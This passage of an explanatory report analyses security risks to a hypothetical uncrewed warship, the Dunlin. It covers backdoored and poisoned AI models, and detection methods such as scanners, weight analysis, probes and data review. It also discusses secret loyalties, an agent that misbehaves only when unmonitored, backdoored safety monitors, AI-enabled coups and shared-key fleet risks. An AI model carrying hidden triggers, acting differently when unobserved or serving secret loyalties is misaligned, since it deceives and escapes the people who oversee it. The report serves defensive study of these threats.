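At sea, a trigger would have to work from different angles and distances, through spray and in poor light. *DETOUR* lists working from several viewpoints as a feature of a practical attack, and it cites a physical-world attack that caused false detections or blinded the detector. Someone could plausibly do the same to a ship's cameras.

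The figure of 250 documents, however, is a poor guide to the risk for the Dunlin. Its sonar and camera models would be trained on recordings and pictures chosen by the navy or its suppliers, so sellers, contractors and insiders would be better placed to poison that data than someone posting on the internet. Such models are also trained on far less data than a language model, and nobody has published how many poisoned recordings it would take to compromise a naval sonar model.

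A backdoor on the Dunlin would also affect only the layer that contains the model. The camera model could hide a boat or label a fishing boat as a missile boat, but it could not approve a target. But the operator who approves targets might be relying on its labels.

### Why passing tests proves little

Behavioural testing, in which testers give the model many inputs and check its answers, finds a backdoor only if the inputs include the trigger. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers.

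Suppose a navy thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that its tests will include the trigger. A clean model always passes, and a backdoored one passes 999 times in 1,000. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.999%, although the navy has learned a lot about how the model normally performs.

Backdoors sometimes respond to more inputs than attackers intend, which helps testers find them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. But they warn that an attacker could use further training to make the trigger more exact. Reese and colleagues also describe an experimental agent that misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it. Such an agent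 could behave well during a test because it is being monitored.

### Looking inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, using 510 different settings, and picks out phrases that recur. It then tests whether each phrase has the effects typical of a trigger: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's answers become more predictable and differ from its normal ones. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

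Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights of two small language models for statistical traces of the trigger, without running the models. A third approach is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for probes on deliberately backdoored models. The table compares these methods with Lamerton and Roger's tests, in which they questioned or prompted the loyal models without looking inside them.

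| Method | What the testers knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and prompts (Lamerton and Roger) | That the model might have a secret loyalty and, in some tests, what activated it | 0% of responses revealed the loyalty |
| The same questions and prompts | Whose interests the model favoured | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Scanner that runs the model (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Neither the trigger nor the response | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
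| Scan of weights alone (Khilar) | Nothing about the backdoor | Ranked part of the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
| Probe (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) | In some tests, nothing about the trigger | Gave a triggered case a higher score than a normal one more than 99% of the time |

If the scanner's detection rate for fixed responses held for the navy's model, a pass would cut the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%, which is much better than behavioural testing. That rate might not hold. The last step used different scores for fixed responses and insecure code, so the researchers had some idea what kind of misbehaviour to measure. The sample of 13 clean models was also small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in six would still have about a 9% chance of clearing them all.

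The scanner is also untested on models that handle pictures or sound. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), many defences for image models assume one label per picture, so they don't transfer to object detectors, which give many labels. Reese and colleagues found that a method built for one kind of model often failed on another. They also found that analysing weights works best on small models, which would suit a sonar classifier, and with a reference set of similar models. A navy with a single specialised sonar model may not have such a set.

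Attackers can adapt to a known method too. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger. The scan's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first in those models, although the trigger still came first in at least one of the places scanned in each. Probes may also fail against a backdoor designed to evade them. They react only when the trigger is present, so using a probe in port can't rule out a backdoor. A probe might still be useful on the Dunlin as an alarm that locks the launcher.

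Interpretability tools are used to work out what a model's internal activity means. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that such tools could distinguish prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but that the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew what it was. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action alone and tried to work back to the trigger. They succeeded in simple models but failed in more realistic ones.

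Even when a method doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger, its results can help an investigator narrow the search. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close in meaning to one model's trigger, though none of them set off the backdoor.

A navy might also use a second AI model to monitor the first. This helps only if the attacker hasn't compromised both. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety monitor, and it recommends getting monitors from an independent source.

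### Checking the data

Searching the training data for poisoned examples avoids some of these problems, because the examples may show the trigger and the response together. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of several datasets for how concerning they were. In the dataset that was 12.5% poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. In the dataset that was 3.1% poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Finding even one poisoned conversation could start an investigation, but the sample from the first dataset probably contained about 12, so the model gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them.

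More careful poisoning may leave nothing suspicious in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack that got past an AI judge even though the judge had been told exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour had to appear in the data, because the model generalised to both from other examples.

Provenance records list where each file came from and who changed it. If a seller turns out to be disloyal, the navy can use the records to find every model trained on that seller's data, even if it can't tell which files were poisoned. The records can't show that a seller was honest, and they help little with a base model whose training data is unpublished.

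### Retraining the model

A navy that suspects a model contains a backdoor could train the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this gradually weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Other researchers found that ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that training on deliberately difficult examples even made them harder to detect.

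More specialised methods work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, described training a smaller model from the larger one as "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. TrojAI's final report still calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be sure that nothing remains.

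The most thorough remedy is to discard the weights and train a new model from trusted data. This is realistic for a small sonar or camera model but very expensive for a large language model. Retraining also requires enough trusted data. A navy can record its own ships freely, but it may have to rely on allies, commercial satellites and chance encounters for examples of an enemy's newest submarine.

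## From one ship to a fleet: shared systems and concentrated command

A navy that trains one sonar model will probably install it on every ship with that sonar. If the model has a backdoor, all those ships have it. Ships can also share a root key, a satellite provider or a control station, and a hostile party who takes control of one of these may gain power over every ship that shares it. When many ships fail at once because they share a part, key, supplier or model, this is called a common-mode failure.

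Another danger of removing crews is that fewer people can refuse an unlawful order when a few people ashore can command a whole fleet.

### Twenty ships and one key

Suppose a navy owns 20 ships like the Dunlin, and each has a 2% chance per year of falling under a hostile party's control. The 2% is invented, since nobody has published a real rate. The expected loss is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 ships a year. If the ships share nothing, the navy has a 33% chance of losing at least one in a given year (1 − 0.98²⁰), and losing all 20 in the same year is practically impossible.

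Now suppose that all 20 ships trust one root key, and that a thief has a 2% chance per year of stealing it. The expected loss is still 0.4 ships a year (2% of 20). The navy would lose ships in far fewer years, but would lose all 20 at once.

| How the 20 ships are divided | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing at least one ship | Chance of losing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared parts | 0.4 ships | 33% | About 1 in 10³⁴ |
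| Four groups of five, each with its own key | 0.4 ships | 7.8% | About 1 in 6 million |
| Two groups of ten | 0.4 ships | 4% | 1 in 2,500 |
| One key for all | 0.4 ships | 2% | 1 in 50 |

The average doesn't show how many ships a navy could lose at once, which is what matters most to it. A navy can replace one ship, and what it learns from the loss may protect the other 19, but it can't replace all 20 in the middle of a war. The yearly risk also adds up to nearly 10% over five years.

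Sharing a key is more dangerous than the table suggests, because a key that opens 20 ships is worth more effort to steal than a key that opens one, and the thief can wait until a war starts before using it. But a navy can guard one key better than 20. If better guarding cut the chance of theft from 2% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to 0.02 ships a year, although the chance of losing the whole fleet would still be 1 in 1,000.

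Real fleets fall between the extremes, because ships from different builders may still use the same satellite network or free software library. If a quarter of each ship's 2% risk comes from one shared part, the chance of losing all 20 is about 0.5%. The harm also depends on which part is compromised. A stolen root key would let a thief command the ships, while a backdoor in a shared camera model might only hide one painted boat from all of them.

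### Different ships under the same control

The US Navy spread the risk in its largest order for uncrewed ships by splitting it among three builders. In September 2026 it ordered ten medium-sized vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) and Saronic Technologies, at about $40 million per ship, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). Leidos, which made the Seahawk's software, completed the tests but did not get a production order. HII will run its ships on its own Odyssey software, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. If the other two builders also use separate software, a malicious update from one supplier would reach only ten of the 30 ships.

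Command is becoming more concentrated at the same time. In the tests for this purchase, each vessel had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. A station that needs to send so few commands can control many ships, but a single false command might also stay in effect for a day if nobody notices it.

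The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software project with up to $100 million in prize money, aims to go further by putting one operator in charge of many kinds of uncrewed vehicle that were never built to work together, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The operator would state the effects, limits and timing in plain language, and the software would turn them into instructions for each machine. An intruder who took the operator's place would get the same help, and so would not need to understand the controls of three different ships.

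A shared control system could undo much of the benefit of having three builders. If each builder's software has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of losing all 30 ships that year is 1 in 125,000. If all 30 are also controlled by one system with a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 in 100. Separate limits on each ship, such as keep-out zones, would reduce the damage only if the shared system couldn't change them.

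Navies have wanted shared control for years. In a presentation, Rothgeb (2020) listed a plan to standardise planning and control across every vehicle under the Navy office responsible for uncrewed vessels. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) described a similar goal for combat systems.

The software firm Havoc and the contractor SAIC are connecting small uncrewed boats to Link 16, a data network that American and allied forces use. Havoc's chief executive told Federal Times (*Autonomous surface vessels to join Pentagon's global C2 network*, 2025) that people only set the task and the boats work out among themselves how to carry it out. SAIC said the Navy envisions thousands of such boats. The companies mostly described the boats sending information back to command centres, so the connection doesn't by itself let everyone on the network command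 them.

### What variety costs

Buying from several suppliers costs more, but the public figures give only a rough idea of how much. The Navy is paying $15 million each to Leidos and two other companies that completed the tests but didn't win a production order. All three can compete for later orders. The payments total less than 4% of the $1.2 billion order, but they were for finished prototypes and don't include the cost of running three kinds of ship for years.

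Making different suppliers' products work together also costs money. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warned that requiring commercial suppliers to meet the Navy's common interface standard could substantially increase the government's costs. Its researchers built a cheaper alternative using commercial hardware and a popular open-source software package. This would help a navy stop depending on a single supplier, but if every supplier adopted the same package, a flaw in it would affect them all.

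Variety also makes the ships harder to maintain. In a request to industry quoted in Defense Daily's *Navy Seeks Vendor-Neutral USV Maintenance Framework*, the Navy said it was buying several new types of uncrewed vessel with lives of about five years, and that fleet units lacked a tool for managing the training and maintenance themselves. A mechanic trained on one type may have to retrain for the next. Captain Jonathan Williams, who was in charge of technology and innovation at the US Fourth Fleet, argued that the Navy had more command-and-control systems than it needed and should cut the number, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Should Consolidate Command-And-Control Platforms For Unmanned Vessels, Official Says*.

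More suppliers also mean more code, and therefore more flaws. Suppose a navy splits its 20 ships among four suppliers. Its security engineers now have four products to examine and examine each less well, so each product's yearly chance of compromise doubles to 4%. The expected yearly loss also doubles, to 0.8 ships, but the chance of losing all 20 falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 400,000. A navy that fears a surprise attack on its whole fleet should probably accept that trade, while one that mostly worries about losing the occasional ship to a thief may not.

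Well-defined interfaces between components can make it cheaper to vary the components across a fleet. The War Zone's *Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reported that the Navy wanted open interfaces between command, perception, machinery control and autonomy software on its medium-sized vessels. A navy could then replace a suspect camera model without replacing the navigation software. It could also keep a second supplier's model in reserve, provided somebody had already tested it on the ship.

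### Crews that could refuse

Using different suppliers protects a fleet from a bad supplier or a stolen supplier key, but not from an admiral or a government that lawfully controls all the ships. On crewed ships, the crews have sometimes provided this missing protection.

The most famous case is the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces were hunting the submarine, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using the torpedo. In the usual version, given in National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016), a launch needed the consent of all three senior officers aboard, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain not to fire. The article calls the details controversial.

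Historians have good reason to doubt the story. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, published Arkhipov's only known public account in English. Arkhipov described searchlights, bursts of cannon fire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the surfaced submarine, but did not mention stopping anyone. The other men who told the story had not seen the exchange on the conning tower. One of them, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. In Ketov's version, Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

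The historian Serhii Plokhy gives more weight to luck. *Nuclear Folly*, The American Scholar's review of his book, says that the signals officer's lamp caught in the hatchway, and the delay gave both men time to read an apology flashed from an American destroyer. Peace News compared the accounts of three officers who were aboard, all of whom said that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind. It nevertheless concludes that Arkhipov probably played an important part in that change. The consent rule may also have been exceptional, since The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* says that the other three submarines needed only two officers' approval.

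The evidence that one person alone vetoed the order is therefore weak. There is better evidence that other people slowed the captain down, because every version that describes the conning tower includes somebody who was in the way or read the situation differently. On the Dunlin, an approved order to fire would go from the operator to the launcher with nobody in between. A navy could add a delay or another person to that path, but would have to do so deliberately.

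The German naval mutiny of 1918 provides firmer evidence. In October, while the German government was negotiating an armistice, the navy's leaders prepared a last attack on the British fleet. Huck (2019) writes in *High Seas Fleet* that they did not inform the new government, and that they seem to have cared more about honour and the navy's future than about any military purpose. The sailors didn't know the details of the plan, but they saw the preparations. Some left their ships, and others sabotaged theirs to keep them from sailing. The mutiny mainly affected a handful of ships, according to 1914-1918-online's *Kiel Mutiny* (2016), yet the command abandoned the attack on the night of 29 October.

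The navy then sent one squadron to Kiel, where thousands of sailors and workers joined protests over the arrested mutineers. Soldiers sent to restore order changed sides. By 9 November the Kaiser had abdicated.

A few hundred men could stop the fleet because it needed them to feed its boilers, and they were motivated to do so because they didn't want to die in a battle they thought would change nothing. Neither condition would hold in an uncrewed fleet. Its operators would be ashore, in much less danger, and a commander who distrusted one operator could give the ships to another. Vice Admiral Scott Conn, a deputy chief of naval operations, said of uncrewed systems in 2023 that "we must ensure obedience is embedded" (Konrad, 2023, *US Navy Admiral Says AI Warships 'Must Obey'*). Most navies would want the same, because a ship that ignores lawful orders is dangerous, but the admirals of 1918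 would also have wanted that obedience for the battle their crews refused to fight.

Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* links the loss of crews to the problem of shared parts. It argues that a soldier who turns traitor does local damage, as when individual Afghan soldiers attacked American troops, but an attacker who hacks a shared system can turn every machine that uses it against its own side. This is broadly right, but the article goes too far in claiming that human disloyalty can never spread through a whole force. At Kiel it spread in days, though still slowly enough for commanders to see it coming and negotiate.

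### The argument that military AI makes coups easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research institute Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check more generally. Even a powerful leader has always needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, to seize power illegally, and those people can refuse, warn others or change sides. If AI systems can do their work, the leader no longer needs their agreement.

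The paper describes three ways this could happen. Heads of government or military commanders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Leaders of AI companies could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that military machines pass their tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them. The paper also argues that a plotter may not need most of the armed forces, since small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army did not intervene. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper, beginning with how people stage coups without AI.

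On a fleet of Dunlins, a president or admiral could create the open kind of loyalty by removing every station but their own from the list of those allowed to command the ships, and every signature would be valid. The secret kind would need update authority, so a supplier or an insider would be better placed to arrange it. The paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That would make a secret loyalty across a whole fleet harder to arrange, but it wouldn't stop a leader who lawfully controls the software that gives all the ships their orders.

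Ships still depend on people in port, which is an obvious weakness in applying this argument to navies. The Navy asked for medium-sized vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, so one going at that speed would run out of fuel in just over four days. The next round of tests doesn't require refuelling at sea. Fuel handlers, mechanics and the people who load missiles could refuse to work, much as the German stokers did. But a coup may be over in less than four days, and a mechanic ashore may not know what a ship will do after it leaves.

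Navies also rarely decide coups. Plotters usually need to hold government buildings, broadcasters and roads in the capital, and a ship can't occupy any of them. Naval force can still matter in a country with exposed ports. In Argentina in September 1955, rebel warships shelled fuel tanks at Mar del Plata and threatened a refinery at La Plata shortly before President Juan Perón fell. Uncrewed ships could do the same. But Perón also faced an army rebellion, and it is hard to think of a coup that ships won by themselves.

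A more basic objection is that crews are an unreliable check. At Kiel on 3 November, soldiers obeyed their officers and fired on protesters, killing at least nine. Crews can also commit abuses that nobody ordered, or join a coup. Software with fixed limits might refuse some orders that frightened or angry people would carry out, although that depends on who can change the limits.

These objections make a purely naval coup unlikely. They apply less to armies and police, where the same technology would matter more. At sea, the more realistic danger is that commanders with lawful control of a fleet start or prolong a war against their government's wishes, as in the German plan of 1918. They would need only a few days of fuel and would not have to control the capital.

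### Exporters with power over their customers' fleets

One state could also gain power over another state's fleet by selling it the ships. Suppose a country sells 12 Dunlins to each of five navies. It prepares the sonar libraries, runs the satellite data service and keeps the key used to sign software updates. It then has some power over 60 foreign ships without stationing anyone aboard.

States have often withheld equipment or support from foreign customers. Because of Russia's actions in Ukraine, France refused in 2014 and 2015 to hand over two helicopter carriers it had built for Russia. The United States cut off spare parts for the F-14 fighters it had sold Iran before the 1979 revolution. A government can also make a private supplier cut off foreign users, as Washington did with Anthropic in June 2026.

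No exporter is publicly known to have used a key or an update to stop or redirect a customer's warship. The F-35's dependence on American support is well documented, but its rumoured kill switch is not. Engineers from NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy laboratory, took their control software for uncrewed boats to a demonstration at a Portuguese naval centre. The demonstration suggests that one country's software can run in another country's naval operations, but it isn't evidence that the United States kept any power over Portuguese boats.

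Withholding support tends to work slowly. Iran kept flying its F-14s against Iraq through the 1980s despite an American embargo on parts. A stop command or a malicious update could work much faster, but probably only once, because the customer would then disconnect the ships, replace the software if it could, and buy from someone else. Other customers might do the same.

An exporter therefore has to weigh the benefit of disabling one customer's fleet against the loss of future sales and of influence over its other customers. Suppose each of the five navies pays $100 million a year for support. If disabling one fleet drove away that customer and two others for ten years, the exporter would lose $3 billion and its power over 36 ships. No sensible government would accept that loss to win a fishing dispute, but it might readily do so if the customer's ships were about to attack its own.

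The cost also depends on whether other buyers think the same could happen to them. France went on to sell fighter jets to Egypt and Qatar in 2015, and Egypt bought the two carriers meant for Russia. Those buyers presumably didn't expect to end up in Russia's position. Disabling ships that a customer had paid for and was relying on in a war would alarm other buyers more than refusing delivery, especially if the reason was a minor dispute.

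Such power can deter a customer without being used, but only if the customer believes it exists, so a secret off switch has no deterrent effect. Openly acknowledging the switch can deter customers, but it will also drive buyers away or lead them to demand their own keys. Exporters may therefore benefit most when a customer can't rule out a switch and won't risk finding out. Deterrence also works better when the customer has no second supplier and expects a long war, because it can't replace the exporter's support and its ships would deteriorate before the fighting ended.

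Smaller pressures are easier to use repeatedly. The exporter could deliver a sonar library two months late and blame testing, or send one customer a less complete version than another. If two of its customers went to war with each other, it could help one side this way without admitting it. A customer might suspect a delay was deliberate but would struggle to prove it, since honest suppliers also deliver late.

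All 60 ships accept software signed with the same key, which also creates a danger that the exporter may not want. A thief who stole the key and could deliver files to the ships could install altered software in five navies at once. None of the five could prevent the theft, because the key is on the exporter's computers.

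## Intrusion on board, detection and recovery

Someone with a stolen signing key can work from another continent, but other intruders have to board the ship or get somebody to carry a device or file aboard. Once inside, they may not need a key, because many industrial control systems, the small computers that run engines and pumps, have no security of their own. Their designers expected them to be installed among trusted equipment.

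### People and devices with a reason to be aboard

On a large ship, hundreds of people may have legitimate access to critical systems, including contractors and equipment vendors. *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues, 2025) notes that these people are often poorly vetted, and that some visitors connect outside devices or memory sticks. The Dunlin would have far fewer visitors, but no crew aboard to watch them. A technician who services its engines might plug a laptop into the machinery controls. If the laptop picked up malware on an earlier job, an honest technician could infect the Dunlin, and then every other ship on the same round.

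Sailors also bring their own equipment aboard. In 2023, senior enlisted sailors on the American warship USS Manchester secretly mounted a Starlink dish on deck to use the internet during a deployment. When other crew members noticed an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network, the organiser renamed it to look like a printer. The dish stayed in use for months, until a technician who had come to install an approved one found it. In *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) cite the installation as a case of people getting around formal safeguards. One mariner they interviewed remembered a submarine captain telling the crew to stop creating Wi-Fi networks with their video games. Another, a civilian specialist, said crews would offer to close their eyes while the specialist installed equipment that cyber security rules prohibited.

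None of these people meant any harm, but an unapproved connection gives an intruder a way around the approved ones. An uncrewed ship has no sailors to set one up, though a contractor might leave a mobile modem attached to the engine controls to avoid a trip to the harbour.

In December 2025 French investigators found remote-access malware, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere, on the Italian ferry Fantastic in the port of Sète. Police arrested a Latvian crew member, and prosecutors suspected that a foreign power was involved. The ferry's owner, GNV, said it had neutralised the intrusion without consequences. The malware's presence is not evidence that anyone could have used it to steer the ship.

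Tests that the Pentagon ran on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017 give a better idea of how far an intruder can get. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published by the Government Accountability Office in 2018, describes testers taking control of systems under development with fairly simple tools, mostly without anyone noticing. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have stopped the weapons from doing their job. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens live. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One system kept out remote intruders but not insiders or people nearby. A ship like the Dunlin, with well-protected links and nobody on deck, could have the same weakness.

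Those results are old, and they came from systems that engineers still had time to repair. GAO's latest findings mostly concern how much testing takes place. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), only four of 19 fast-track programmes had completed, or planned to complete, key cyber security assessments before moving to their next stage. Fewer of the largest programmes did such assessments before key decisions than in the previous year. Several programmes plan to test later than the guidance recommended, when flaws are harder to fix.

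The Pentagon's operational test office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). After an order in May 2025, the office's civilian posts for cyber assessment fell from ten to five, then recovered to nine by January 2026. Its naval warfare posts fell from 15 to six and recovered only to eight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Less oversight makes it harder to know which new weapons, if any, are as easy to break into as those of 2017.

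### What crews do when something goes wrong

Testers can tell the crew afterwards what they did, but after a real intrusion the crew have to work it out for themselves. Von Brock and colleagues interviewed 20 American military mariners between August 2025 and January 2026 to study how crews might do this. Fifteen worked for the Coast Guard, four worked for the Navy, and one was a Marine serving on a Navy ship. Most had stood watch as the officer in charge of a ship.

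Sixteen of the mariners worked through three scenarios. In the first, GPS gives a false position in clear weather. In the second, the crew lose control of propulsion in heavy traffic. In the third, all electronic navigation fails at night in a busy channel. The researchers asked the mariners what they would do immediately and what they would check to find the cause.

All but one would first make the ship safe, often by slowing down or heading for open water or an anchorage. Ten would prepare the anchor, ten would call for more people to help, and nine would warn nearby ships. Twelve would switch to a backup, such as a second GPS receiver or manual navigation. Five would navigate by eye if electronic navigation failed. Few would investigate the faulty equipment before the ship was safe.

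When participants looked for a cause, they mostly looked for an ordinary one. Fifteen of the 16 would check for physical damage, ten would restart the equipment and five would check the power. For the false position, six would look at details such as the number of satellites or the signal strength. One officer said, "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first." In the third scenario, only one participant would have assumed an attack, reasoning that it would be suspicious to lose only the critical navigation screens.

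This order keeps the ship safe whatever the cause, because slowing down helps whether the engine controls are broken or hacked. But it gives an intruder time, since someone who has taken over the propulsion keeps control while engineers search for a burst pipe. Restarting a computer can also wipe the evidence in its memory. Crews depend on specialists ashore to confirm an attack. A participant who had worked on such a team said that a specialist would be on the next flight, but that would not help much if the ship were in mid-ocean.

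Attacks are harder to recognise when the equipment still seems to work. Of the 20 participants, 18 expected to recognise an attack by an obvious failure, and only six stressed the need to check instruments against one another. Yet some of the consequences they feared most, such as hijacked weapons or a false position that takes a warship into another country's waters, could happen while systems appear normal.

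Their training partly explains this. Seventeen had taken the same annual online course, and 13 called it largely irrelevant to work on a ship. Eighteen said their cyber training didn't distinguish office computers from equipment such as engines and navigation systems. By contrast, a reactor operator described daily drills for physical emergencies and credited them with saving the boat from real fires and flooding.

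The study is limited because participants described what they thought they would do, and the researchers found most of them through personal contacts. They could not discuss classified procedures, so warships may have better methods than the interviews suggest. The basic order of response is still believable because it matches what navigation textbooks have long taught.

### The same faults on an empty ship

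The Dunlin has no crew to look out of the window or prepare the anchor, so its designers have to put some of that seamanship into software. For example, when the sensors disagree, the software could make the ship slow down, keep clear of traffic and report the problem. Software could cross-check the sensors better than a crew, because it can compare GPS with radar, water depth and the inertial estimate every second for ten days. But an intruder who controls the computer making the comparison can make it report that everything agrees, so the check should run on separate hardware.

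Two accidents in the summer of 2025 show how hard it can be to tell a fault from an attack. During a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

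A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a report carried by TRT World, that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. Nothing in the report suggests an attack, but an intruder able to send a false throttle command could have caused the same sudden acceleration, and the captain in the water could not have told whether a fault or an attack was responsible.

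Investigators need records from before the accident, stored where an intruder can't change them. For the Dunlin, useful evidence might include the following.

| What the shore station sees | Ordinary cause | Hostile cause | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden acceleration | Fault in the autonomy software | False throttle command | The engine controller's own log of commands and where they came from |
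| Loss of contact | Overheated radio | Jamming | Whether other ships nearby lost contact too |
| Jump in position | Faulty GPS receiver | Spoofing | Radar bearings on the coast |
| A boat that the camera model missed | Poor light | Backdoor in the model | The stored pictures, run through a different model |

Unattended machinery can also fail without an intruder. In *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, Panter and Falcone (2022) argue that the focus on hackers has hidden this more basic problem. An uncrewed ship's computers monitor its generators and cooling systems but also depend on them, so a small fault in this machinery can weaken the computers that are supposed to report it.

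If sea life clogs the Dunlin's cooling-water intake, nobody is aboard to clear it. The cooling weakens, the computers overheat, and they start to lose data or shut down before they can report the cause. A power interruption may also force the ship to load new cryptographic keys, and if that fails, engineers have to solve the problem remotely. From the shore station, garbled data, lost contact and failed authentication would look very much like an intrusion.

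The argument is from 2022, and Sea Hunter's long voyage in 2026 suggests that the machinery has improved. But a larger fleet will still produce many unexplained faults, which make attacks hard to pick out. Suppose a fleet of 20 Dunlins has 1,000 such faults a year, one of them caused by an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary faults would raise about 21 alarms, of which 20 would be false. If every alarm stopped a ship, the navy would interrupt 20 patrols needlessly to catch one intruder. A better automatic response would disrupt the patrol less and be easy to reverse, such as locking the launcher and slowing down while people examine the records.

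### Recovering control, step by step

Suppose a contractor's laptop has put malware on the Dunlin's machinery network, and on the fourth day of the patrol the engines stop responding to commands. Staff at the shore station suspect an intruder. The order of their next steps matters because some would be wasted if taken too early.

The ship isolates the machinery network from the navigation system, the launcher and the satellite link so that the intruder can't move between them. GAO illustrates the danger with the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. The attackers got in through a refrigeration and heating subcontractor, reached the payment system because it shared a network with less sensitive equipment, and took data on 41 million customers.

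Isolation works only if the designers have provided places to cut the network, and it leaves the navigation software unable to control the engines. Cutting every outside link would shut out the lawful command along with the intruder, so the ship should keep one restricted link for signed orders. Before anything restarts, the ship should copy the logs and memory contents to storage that the infected computers can't reach.

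**The ship falls back to independent controls.** A simpler controller that the malware can't reach takes over the engines and rudder and keeps the ship slow and clear of traffic. Von Brock and colleagues recommend keeping some analogue components in engineering systems so that operators can intervene. A sailor on a crewed ship may be able to work a valve by hand, but the Dunlin needs a separate circuit and motor to do it.

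The ship can check its software for tampering by comparing hashes of every program and trained model on board with a list the navy signed before the patrol. Separate hardware has to calculate the new hashes by reading the storage directly, because malware on an infected computer could report the expected values. If any hash differs, the ship wipes the affected computer and reinstalls its software from a trusted copy.

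The trusted copy should already be on board in storage that nobody can alter at sea. Sending 20 gigabytes of software over a satellite link at 10 megabits per second would take about four and a half hours. Over long-range radio at 2,400 bits per second, it would take more than two years.

The copy also has to be older than the intrusion. If the contractor's laptop infected the software before the navy made the copy, reinstalling from that copy would bring the malware back. Even a copy made before the intrusion contains the flaw that let the intruder in, along with any backdoor already in the models.

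The ship needs new keys because the intruder may have copied any that were stored on an infected computer. They have to be created after the software is clean, or the malware can steal them too. The ship creates a new pair inside secure hardware and sends fleet command the public half. Fleet command then needs proof that the new key came from the Dunlin, which the old key can no longer provide. The ship could carry a reserve key for this purpose, in a device that has never been connected to the infected network. Without a reserve key, an engineer has to go aboard.

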